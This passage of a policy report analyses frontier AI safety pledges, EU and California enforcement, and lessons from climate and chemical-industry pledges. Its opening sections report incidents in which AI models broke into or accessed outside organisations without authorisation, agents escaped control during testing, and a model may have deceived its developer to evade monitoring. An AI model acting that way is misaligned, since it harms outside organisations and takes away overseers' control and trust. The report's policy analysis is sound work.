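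The Commission's first inquiry under its new powers concerns OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, drawing on Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

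On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and both incidents happened during tests. MLex (2026) reported in September that some lawmakers and lawyers doubted whether the Act covered such cases and asked whether the EU should update it.

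Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models, reads the exemption more narrowly, as ending once a company deploys a model in any way, including among its own staff. The Act would then cover a model that writes a laboratory's code, even if no customer ever used it. This reading is less helpful against OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because an experimental model undergoing a test may not have been deployed at all.

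People familiar with the Commission's plans described another argument to Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would then judge how the company managed risk, with the escape as evidence. Both companies have also signed the Code, whose risk management covers a model's development as well as its sale. But a code cannot extend the law to cover what the legislature exempted, so a court could still side with the companies.

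If the exemption covers everything before release, EU law enforces the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high, but the promise not to *develop* one remains voluntary.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the same break-in. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

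The title page lists two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against conditions that endanger a whole community, and it does not require the state to show that OpenAI misled anyone. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

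SB 53 fits the Hugging Face case poorly. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody reported any of these. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count as an incident, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state could still argue that OpenAI failed to follow its published framework. The Unfair Competition Law would let the state include that breach in the case, because a violation of another statute can count as an unlawful practice.

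The older law could also lead to larger penalties, because a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, at up to $2,500 each. In 2020 a California judge used this law and a related one on false advertising to order Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million over its marketing of surgical mesh. An appeals court later reduced the sum to $302 million.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". No court has ruled on the allegations. But the state has already demanded documents from the company under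 threat of a court order, which the Seoul text gave neither the British nor the South Korean government the power to do.

### When a broken promise is deception

A company that breaks a public promise has not necessarily deceived anyone, because it may have been sincere when it made the promise and changed its mind later. To prove deception, a prosecutor needs to show that the company never meant to keep its word or, more often, that it made a false statement about what it was already doing. California's case against OpenAI is mainly of the second type, since it concerns claims about safeguards that were supposedly in place.

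California's courts have applied this law to voluntary standards before. In 2002 the state's supreme court allowed a suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories to proceed, rejecting the company's argument that free speech fully protected those statements. Nike settled the following year, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

A 2011 federal case is closer to the Seoul commitments. The Federal Trade Commission accused Google of misrepresenting its compliance with Safe Harbor, a voluntary arrangement under which American companies declared that they followed European privacy principles. Once Google had joined, it could not claim to comply while doing something else. Safe Harbor was easier to enforce than the Seoul text because companies renewed their declarations every year and the commission had agreed to police them.

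The same reasoning could apply to a company that says it is keeping its Seoul commitments when it is not. Google said in August 2025 that it was fulfilling them, which is a statement about the present and not just a promise. A prosecutor would still have to prove the statement false, and phrases like "as appropriate" and "if at all" would make that difficult. A specific claim in a framework or model card, such as that the company tested a model in an isolated environment, would be much easier to disprove.

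Consumer law has the same drawback as SB 53, since the company that says least about its safeguards is the hardest to sue for deception. State attorneys general are more likely to bring these cases than the Federal Trade Commission, because the commission is part of a federal government that prefers voluntary pledges.

### Can Washington override these laws?

Congress can override state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that does so. Some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

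President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct government lawyers to challenge one in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

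Washington has a second, less noticed way to limit SB 53. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and the federal government, so an administration could release a company from part of the law without a vote in Congress by writing a conflicting term into a contract. The word "strictly" keeps this exception narrow, because an ordinary contract to supply software would not forbid the company from publishing its framework.

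In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Anthropic drafted its own bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

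The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. A federal judge would decide, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, from BagheeraAltered's security newsletter (2026). The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, the central subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so developers could be left without those duties unless the federal law imposed equivalent ones.

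Anthropic said the bill contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Events in June support that concern, because the government used export law to halt two of Anthropic's own models without publicly showing that they posed any such danger. The halt also gave the company an interest in a higher legal bar for stopping models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

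A federal law that overrides only state AI rules might not stop California's suit against OpenAI, because the suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which apply to every business. Congress would have to write a much broader exemption to protect AI companies from ordinary rules against deception, and that would be hard to defend to voters.

Washington cannot repeal the EU's AI Act, but it can make enforcement costly. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Export law could obstruct enforcement more directly. If the US government again restricted foreigners' access to a model, as it did in June 2026, an American developer might need a licence from Washington before letting the Commission's staff test it.

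## How did corporate climate pledges fare when Washington changed course?

American companies largely carried on with their climate pledges after President Trump announced the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017, and most pledges also survived his second withdrawal in 2025. US banks were the main exception. They began leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, amid claims by American lawmakers that membership broke competition law, and the alliance closed in October 2025. Researchers have struggled, though, to find any effect of the targets on companies' emissions. The climate record is longer than the AI one, covering two changes of policy and thousands of companies.

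### "We Are Still In"

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set their own goals for cutting greenhouse gases, and many companies then set targets to match. On 10 May 2017, the heads of 30 large companies, from 3M to Walt Disney, published a letter urging Trump to support the agreement, as Trellis' *Once-loud companies quiet about Trump’s latest Paris Agreement pullout* (2025) recounts. Trump announced on 1 June that the US would withdraw.

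Four days later, a coalition of companies, cities, states and universities launched a declaration called "We Are Still In". The first signatories included 902 businesses and investors (Perkins, 2017, *Group representing $6.2 trillion of the US economy says they're 'still in'*). The coalition put their combined annual revenue at $1.4 trillion and listed Google and Microsoft among them (We Are Still In, 2017). Amazon and Facebook (now Meta) also signed (Huddleston, 2017, *Apple, Amazon, and Facebook Join Campaign Supporting Paris Climate Agreement*). All four companies later signed the Seoul commitments. The coalition reported having 1,800 companies and investors by June 2018 (We Are Still In, 2018, *One Year Later, Companies and Investors Are ‘Still In’*).

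A company could sign the declaration without naming a target, a deadline or a figure that anyone could check. The coalition's website calls the declaration a "joint statement of support" for the Paris Agreement, and We Are Still In invited organisations to join it "and/or" submit a contribution of their own. The Seoul text went further by requiring a public document by a fixed date.

### What companies did after the first withdrawal

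Early signs suggested that little would change. In a survey of 76 senior managers at large American and European companies, most of the sustainability executives expected business as usual (The Conference Board, *US Leaving Paris Accord*, 2017). In October 2017, US companies made up a fifth of the 159 on an "A list" for ambitious environmental policies compiled by CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' climate data (Reuters, *U.S. Companies Are Leading the Way in Setting Climate Change Policies*, 2017). Both results date from the first five months after Washington changed course, too early to show whether companies would follow through.

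Klaus, Nishi and colleagues (2023), in *CSR activity in response to the Paris Agreement exit*, looked at a longer period, comparing American companies in the industries that emit the most carbon with those in other industries over the three years before and after the announcement. The environmental performance of the high-carbon companies improved significantly faster after the announcement. The effect was stronger for companies that people searched for more often on Google, the study's measure of public attention. American companies also narrowed the gap with their European counterparts, according to *New research explores how U.S. corporate climate change plans shifted*, a summary by Elon University, where one of the researchers works.

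The researchers offer two explanations. Companies had already spent money to cut emissions and would have wasted it by stopping, especially if a later president might rejoin the agreement. Public pressure also rose after the announcement, and a heavy polluter could protect its reputation by showing that it had not changed course.

This is good evidence that polluters did not use the withdrawal as an excuse to stop. But the study relies on companies' social responsibility reports and on scores from Refinitiv, a financial data provider. The researchers say that public pressure tends to increase such reporting, so some of the improvement may be better publicity.

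A second study, *Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance* (2024), used pollution data and found that companies whose managers talked more about the environment polluted less. This association was stronger after the withdrawal announcement than while the United States was committed to the agreement. But it is only a correlation, and managers of cleaner companies may simply have more to say about the environment. Neither study separated companies that had signed "We Are Still In" from those that hadn't, so neither can show that signing made a difference.

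### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The second turn went differently for banks. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a UN-backed group whose members worked to cut the emissions they financed through loans and investments, aiming for a net-zero economy by 2050. Net zero means any remaining emissions are balanced by removing the same amount from the atmosphere. At its peak, it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

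| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The alliance launches |
| Late 2024 | Members begin to leave after Trump's election, starting with US banks |
| April 2025 | The alliance gives banks more flexibility in its guidance on climate targets |
| By August 2025 | Canadian and British banks have also left |
| 27 August 2025 | The alliance suspends its activities and asks members to vote on its future |
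| 3 October 2025 | It announces the result and closes at once |

Banks in the United States were the first to leave the climate banking alliance, followed by banks in Canada, according to the trade news site ESG Dive (2025). The alliance had also lost major British members by the time it closed, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*. It made its guidance more flexible in April, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), but banks kept leaving. The alliance proposed replacing membership with what its UN host, UNEP FI (2025), called a "framework initiative", and the remaining members agreed. Its guidance stayed online for any bank that wanted it.

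Some US lawmakers had alleged that belonging to the alliance breached antitrust rules, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit their business, so a joint climate commitment was easier to challenge than one bank's own lending policy. A bank could reduce its legal risk by leaving the alliance while keeping its own target.

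A bank that left had therefore not necessarily abandoned its climate policy. But a year later, leading banks were scaling back their own net-zero commitments, and some had withdrawn them altogether, according to Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026).

Other investor groups had mixed results. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its activities in early 2025, shortly after it lost BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. But Climate Action 100+, whose members press 169 large polluters to cut emissions, still had more than 600 members in July 2025, although some had left since 2024, according to an updated working paper by Hastreiter (2024).

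### How many companies dropped their targets?

Outside finance, few companies openly abandoned their climate pledges. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026), which follows nearly 2,000 large listed companies worldwide, found that 51% of the American ones had a net-zero target in November 2026, down from 52% a year earlier. In China the share rose from 23% to 28%. Worldwide, 78% of companies with a target had a plan for meeting it, up from 69%, but only 11% met all seven of the tracker's minimum standards for a credible target.

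Net Zero Tracker also looked at how the world's 50 largest listed companies had changed their targets, for example by lowering milestones, covering fewer emissions or rewriting commitments as aspirations. A simple count of targets would miss these changes. More of the companies had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them. Most of the weakening came after the start of 2024, particularly at banks and oil and gas companies.

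Companies were revising their climate targets long before Washington changed course in 2025. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) covers the targets that 2,986 US-listed companies announced between 2000 and 2024. Of the companies with at least one emissions target, 83% had revised a target before its deadline. About 42% of the revisions made a target less ambitious, 15% made it more ambitious and 44% left the level unchanged. These revisions happened under presidents of both parties, so a weakened target in 2025 is not by itself a sign of political pressure.

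Salvador (2026) reports in *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* that the number of companies with targets in the same database fell 7%, from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024. The drop came before Trump returned to office. A few companies may have anticipated the election result, but his second withdrawal from Paris cannot explain most of the drop.

Domestic politics may have mattered more when companies first made their pledges. Aldy and colleagues found that net-zero targets multiplied soon after the Biden administration set a national goal of net zero by 2050. Many other governments adopted similar goals in those years, so Washington was not the only possible influence.

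Companies also became quieter. In early 2025, Trellis asked 29 of the 30 companies behind the 2017 letter whether they would write another. None said they would. Two said they knew of no such plan, three declined to comment, two sent general statements about their existing commitments and the other 22 did not reply. Trellis attributed the silence partly to fear of retaliation by Trump, but 18 of the companies had also changed chief executive since 2017. Eleven of the 30 still belonged to America Is All In, a coalition that supports halving US emissions by 2030.

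Leading US companies were still publishing sustainability reports in 2026, according to Sustainability Online's *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts* (2026), even as the federal government prepared to drop a climate disclosure rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule in 2024 but suspended it almost immediately because of lawsuits.

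### Did the targets reduce emissions?

A company can keep a target and miss it, or meet it by doing what it would have done anyway. Aldy and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether adopting a target changes emissions. They used annual emissions reports to the federal government from 2011 to 2023, covering 257 industrial facilities, such as steel mills, refineries and cement works, owned by 35 companies. They compared each facility's emissions before and after its owner adopted a climate target, using facilities whose owners never adopted one as a control group.

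Emissions were 0.2% lower after a company adopted a target, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 7%. Emissions at facilities in California's carbon market, which charges companies for their emissions, fell about 4% relative to the same owners' facilities elsewhere, but this estimate was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers call the results preliminary and do not claim to have measured cause and effect. The test covered only 35 companies, so it could have missed a modest effect.

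Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied net-zero pledges using a larger dataset on emissions and climate governance. They matched companies that had made a pledge with similar ones that had not, and compared how the two groups changed. They found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. That does not rule out later cuts, since most of these pledges run to mid-century.

About 72% of companies with climate pledges were also behind schedule over the past decade, and the average company was cutting emissions 5.8 percentage points more slowly than it had promised, according to ECGI, a research network on corporate governance. *Firm Commitments* (2023) adds that pledges mainly attracted companies already willing to act and met more resistance from those that most needed to cut emissions.

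### Why the two turns had different results

In 2017, Washington stopped supporting the Paris goals but attached no penalty to signing "We Are Still In", so a company could please its customers and staff while giving up almost nothing. By 2025, a bank in the alliance faced accusations of illegal conduct, and chief executives had reason to fear being singled out for speaking up. Aldy and colleagues point out that aligning with a government's climate policy can itself benefit a company, and that this benefit may shrink when the government is hostile.

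The order of exits fits this explanation, because US banks left first. Canadian and British banks left too, although Washington was not their home government. Large foreign banks do business in the United States and could face legal trouble there. The alliance was also less useful to its other members without the big American banks, so some of the later exits may have had nothing to do with American pressure.

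Rules set outside Washington helped keep other pledges in place. Cordella and Devarajan (2019) observed in *Firms' and States' Responses to Laxer Environmental Standards* that after 2017 some states adopted tougher environmental standards while companies kept investing in low-carbon technology. Many companies also plan around foreign carbon prices. The chemicals company Dow weighs investments using an internal carbon price in line with the European and Californian markets, and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries uses one based on Singapore's carbon tax. Such a company has little to gain from dropping its target when the president changes, because it must still pay for its emissions.

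How much a pledge requires companies to change probably matters as well. Companies only had to sign the 2017 declaration, whereas banks in the alliance were supposed to change whom they lent to. Oil and gas companies, the other group that retreated most, would have to change their main product. Deadlines have also come closer. In 2025, PepsiCo moved its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050, and Walmart said it would probably miss its 2025 target. Both might have happened even under a government friendlier to climate action.

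### What carries over to AI pledges

The 2017 withdrawal is the closer parallel to Washington's retreat from frontier safety, because the government did not openly penalise companies for their Seoul promises. The banks' experience shows what penalties could do. The Seoul commitments have no membership to resign from, and each company makes its promises separately, which gives the companies some protection against the charge made against the banks. A joint agreement between AI laboratories to slow down would offer less protection, because competitors would be agreeing to limit their output. That gives the laboratories another reason to want government backing for any slowdown.

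Companies seldom renounced their climate targets but very often rewrote them, so a retreat from AI safety pledges may also appear as a revision. Several AI companies have rewritten their safety frameworks. Some climate pledges were conditional from the start. The electricity producer Constellation promises carbon-free generation by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". A competitor clause in an AI framework is similar, but depends on rivals' behaviour instead of the government's.

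Other features of the climate record do not apply well to the Seoul commitments. Only eleven American companies signed, so one company's decision changes the share that kept a promise by nine percentage points. Dietz and Hastreiter matched signatories with similar companies that had not signed, but researchers cannot do the same for Seoul because there are hardly any other American frontier developers.

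AI companies also have much less time. PepsiCo could postpone its goal by ten years without giving a rival any obvious advantage. An AI company that delays a model by even a few months may fall behind its competitors, and it has to decide whether to accept that risk with every new model. Past spending also does less to keep AI companies to their pledges, because a safeguard built for one model may not be good enough for the next, whereas a wind farm keeps producing clean power whoever is president.

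Climate researchers can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but no common unit exists for adding up the risk from AI models. The carbon count is imperfect, since a company can lower its total by selling a factory, and many companies disclose only part of their emissions. Still, a tonne is the same at every company, and large American industrial plants have had to report theirs to the federal government. Even with thirteen years of measurements from 257 facilities, Aldy and colleagues could not tell whether a climate target had changed anything. Anyone trying to measure the effect of the Seoul commitments has far less to work with.

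## Was Washington's change of course the cause of what was dropped?

Washington's change of course was probably not the main cause of what American companies dropped from their Seoul commitments. Anthropic widened its competitor clause three months before the change, and most signatories whose governments never turned away from AI safety kept their promises less well than the Americans did. Competition is a better explanation, since companies kept most of the promises that were easy to keep and weakened the one that could have slowed them down relative to competitors. Federal policy had a narrower effect, making it less likely that a law would soon bind every rival. Nobody can say how large this effect was, because so few companies signed and so much changed at the same time.

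### Pledges under the threat of law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves because they expect the government to do it otherwise. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy", with hierarchy meaning the state's power to impose rules. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, applied the idea to self-regulation by European industry. The threat of law has to be credible for this to work, so a company that stops believing in it loses one of its reasons to keep its pledge.

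Companies can also use pledges to prevent legislation. In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) call this the preemption view. Companies show that they can regulate themselves, and the people who wanted a law conclude that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Governments can do the same, as when President George W. Bush's administration set up voluntary programmes on global warming in place of mandatory rules.

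A credible threat of legislation is not always enough. Meyer studied the European intermodal transport industry, which moves freight in containers that pass between lorries, trains and ships. The industry thought the European Commission was very likely to legislate, and public bodies had considerable control over the private negotiations, but self-regulation still did not turn out as the theory predicted.

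### Reputation as a benefit of membership

A company may also keep a pledge because doing so improves its reputation with customers, investors or staff. Outsiders can rarely see how a company runs its factories, so they cannot easily tell careful companies from careless ones. Potoski and Prakash argue that a voluntary programme can solve this problem by giving its members a recognised brand. They compare such programmes to clubs because all members can use the brand at once but non-members cannot use it.

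The brand is only valuable if members keep their commitments. Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against members who don't: outside audits, disclosure and penalties. The Seoul commitments include some disclosure but no outside audits or penalties, and a company that has published nothing is still listed as a signatory. Potoski and Prakash also warn that a programme's sponsors may quietly weaken its standards once it has a good name, because reputations change slowly. Each Seoul signatory writes its own safety framework, so each can weaken its own standards in the same way.

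Clubs can improve their members' conduct. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, an earlier study by Potoski and Prakash, examined the effect of joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, on about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. Facilities that joined obeyed environmental law better than they would have otherwise, even after the researchers allowed for their past records and the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to join.

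The researchers think reputation and audits explain the improvement, but they had no direct evidence of why it happened. They also measured compliance with existing laws, whereas American AI companies had almost no laws on frontier risk to comply with in May 2024.

### Authority without a government behind it

Some private rules spread without much help from any state. Rodney Bruce Hall and Thomas Biersteker's *The Emergence of Private Authority in Global Governance* (2002) collects cases in which people accepted rules made by private bodies as legitimate. Jessica Green's *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014) distinguishes authority that governments delegate from authority that private actors build themselves by writing rules that others choose to adopt. One of her examples of the second kind is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method of counting a company's emissions that two non-profits developed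 and many companies now use.

Safety frameworks have spread in a similar way. Anthropic wrote the first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar ones. Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union then wrote such frameworks into their rules. If companies publish frameworks because everyone in their field now considers them normal, a new president should make little difference.

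This explanation better explains why the documents exist than how strict they are. People in the field can agree that every serious developer should have a framework and also that no developer should have to pause alone.

### Costs that nobody will bear alone

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group tend to rely on one another to provide a shared benefit. In a small group, one member may gain so much from the benefit that providing it is worthwhile even if the others contribute nothing. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so Olson's reasoning might seem to suggest that one of them would accept the disadvantages of caution for everyone's benefit.

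A pause is much harder to provide alone than the shared goods Olson had in mind. A company that pauses lowers the total risk a little, which benefits its rivals even if they don't pause. But those rivals also take its customers and its place at the frontier. Anthropic described its change of policy in February 2026 as "driven by a collective action problem" of this kind.

Shared pledges are also vulnerable to adverse selection and moral hazard, which Lenox (2004) discusses alongside free riding in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*. Adverse selection here means that poor performers join to look like good ones. Moral hazard means that a company signs but does not do the work, because nobody can see whether it has.

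### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry provides the best-known test of a pledge without penalties. In the 1980s a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. It made the programme compulsory for its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

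The programme had much in common with the Seoul commitments. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no performance levels. A member had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, just as AI companies decide their own thresholds. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed themselves once a year, no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

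King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic releases that plants reported up to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally release, then scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

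Members were dirtier than non-members in the same lines of business. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had the most to gain if the industry's reputation recovered. After joining the programme, they improved no faster than non-members. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but the researchers advise caution about this difference, which was not statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies.

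Other reasons for caution are that members may have reported their releases more honestly, which would have made them look more polluting, and that the models explained little of the variation between companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and non-members sped up their reductions after 1990 while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme did some good, though not in the way its founders promised.

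From 2005 the association required members to get outside certification, which should have dealt with the most obvious weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities.

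These results are discouraging for the White House accord of September 2026, whose main improvement on Seoul is an outside auditor. ISO 14001 did better with audits, possibly because its members had definite legal limits to meet. An auditor can do little when a standard lets each company set its own level of performance.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, had disappointing results even though there was no political change like the one in 2025 and the government regulated chemical plants throughout. Voluntary promises without penalties can therefore be weak even when government policy is steady. Some slippage by AI companies after January 2025 was to be expected whoever was president, so its timing alone is poor evidence that Washington's change of course caused it.

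### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how politics could matter and when it wouldn't. The numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars.

Suppose keeping a pledge costs a company 100 and gains it 30 in reputation. The company also thinks there is a 40% chance of regulation that would cost it 200, and that keeping the pledge would prevent it. Avoiding a 40% chance of losing 200 is worth 80, so the total benefit is 110 and the company keeps its pledge.

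A new government then takes office, and the chance of regulation falls to 10%. Avoiding regulation is now worth only 20, so the total benefit of keeping the pledge falls to 50 and the company drops it. Later, a foreign government passes a law that gives the company an expected penalty of 63 for breaking the pledge (for example, a 21% chance of a fine of 300). The total benefit rises to 113 and the company keeps the pledge again, although policy at home has not changed.

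| Situation | Reputation | Home regulation avoided | Foreign fine avoided | Total benefit | Cost | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong threat of law at home | 30 | 80 | 0 | 110 | 100 | Keep |
| Weak threat at home | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 100 | Drop |
| Weak threat at home, foreign law | 30 | 20 | 63 | 113 | 100 | Keep |
| The same, with careless rivals | 30 | 20 | 63 | 113 | 150 | Drop |

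The last row adds competition. If rivals ignore the pledge and take some of the company's customers, keeping the pledge might cost 150 instead of 100, and then even the foreign fine isn't enough to make the company keep it.

A small change in the chance of regulation at home can change the company's decision. Without a foreign law, the company keeps the pledge only if 30 plus 200 times that chance is at least 100, which means a chance of 35% or more. It would therefore drop the pledge if the chance fell from 40% to 34%. A fall from 30% to zero would make no difference, because the company would already have dropped the pledge. With the foreign fine in place, a 3.5% chance of regulation at home is enough for the company to keep it. A promise that costs only 20 survives in every row because of reputation alone.

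The weakest assumption is that one company can prevent regulation by behaving well. If politicians also look at other companies, its good behaviour might lower the chance of regulation only from 40% to 36%. That reduction is worth 8 to the company instead of 80, so it drops the pledge even under the strong threat. The threat of law therefore works best on companies that act together, or on one so prominent that its conduct could decide whether politicians regulate.

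### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about the record.

| Explanation | Timing | Reasons companies give | Companies outside the US | Cheap and costly promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat of law at home | Loosening after January 2025, tightening when federal concern returns | Federal policy | Better compliance, since their governments did not turn | Costly promises go when the threat fades |
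| Reputation | Loosening when the public pays less attention | Improvements to the policy | Depends on their customers and critics | Visible promises last, hidden ones suffer |
| Private authority | Little change in January 2025 | Good practice in the field | Similar to American companies in the same professional circles | Both last while peers regard them as normal |
| Competition | Loosening as rivals close in or a threshold comes near | Rivals | Similar to American companies equally close to the frontier | Promises that slow a company down go first |

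These predictions are specific enough to turn out wrong, though they are rough, and a determined defender of any of the four could stretch it to fit most outcomes.

### Timing

Anthropic's competitor clause of October 2024 is the clearest evidence against blaming the change of president. Defenders of the threat-of-law explanation can reply that the threat had already weakened when Governor Newsom vetoed California's broader AI safety bill at the end of September 2024, about two weeks before the clause took effect. But two weeks is very little time to rewrite such a policy, and Anthropic could use the clause only if it pressed the US government to regulate. Companies could also have guessed who would win the election, but a company that expected Washington to lose interest would have had little reason to make lobbying Washington a condition.

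American companies did not drop their promises in the months after the inauguration either, and five of them published their first frameworks in that period. In May 2025, Anthropic restated its promise to hold back dangerous models. It didn't drop its general duty to pause until February 2026, thirteen months after the change in Washington and two weeks after it said that one of its models was becoming hard to place below a threshold. This timing suggests that competition and approaching thresholds explain the decision better than politics does.

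The delay does not fully rule out Washington's change of course as a cause, because large policies take a long time to change. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, began pushing for it in February 2025, the month after the inauguration. But he has said that poor prospects for regulation did not prompt the change, because by then they were no longer new to him.

Federal concern returned in June 2026, which allows a second test in the opposite direction. If companies had weakened their promises because that concern had faded, some might have restored them when it returned. xAI instead removed its numerical thresholds that same month. Anthropic announced a pause on new models in November, but by early December it had not restored its duty to pause. This is not a strong test, because six months is short and Washington was asking for voluntary cooperation, not threatening a general law.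 In the invented example, the chance of regulation could have risen from 10% to 30% without changing what the company did.

### The reasons companies gave

Only Anthropic has plainly connected the loosening to politics, and even in its policy the main reason given was competition. According to Semafor, a company executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

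OpenAI's competitor clause and Google's conditional safeguards also depend on what other developers do. Neither depends on who is in the White House.

A company's stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, because a company that finds a promise hard to keep has an incentive to blame its rivals or the government. A safety-minded company would also rather blame the government's indifference than its own wish to stay ahead. Anthropic's earlier behaviour gives its account some support, though, since it wrote the conditional exit and the plan to seek regulation into its policy in 2024, before it could blame the new administration.

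Anthropic's two outside reasons also describe much the same problem. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, and a law that bound every company would remove most of that disadvantage. Washington made a solution less likely while models were getting closer to the thresholds at which one would be needed, but it did not create the rivalry between AI companies.

Even this effect depends on what would have happened under a different president. President Biden's executive order required developers to report on their largest models, but it didn't require them to adopt safeguards or stop development. Congress was also divided in 2024. A law strict enough to hold back Anthropic's rivals by February 2026 would have been unlikely under any administration, so Washington's change of course can at most have reduced a small chance to almost nothing.

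### Companies whose governments did not turn

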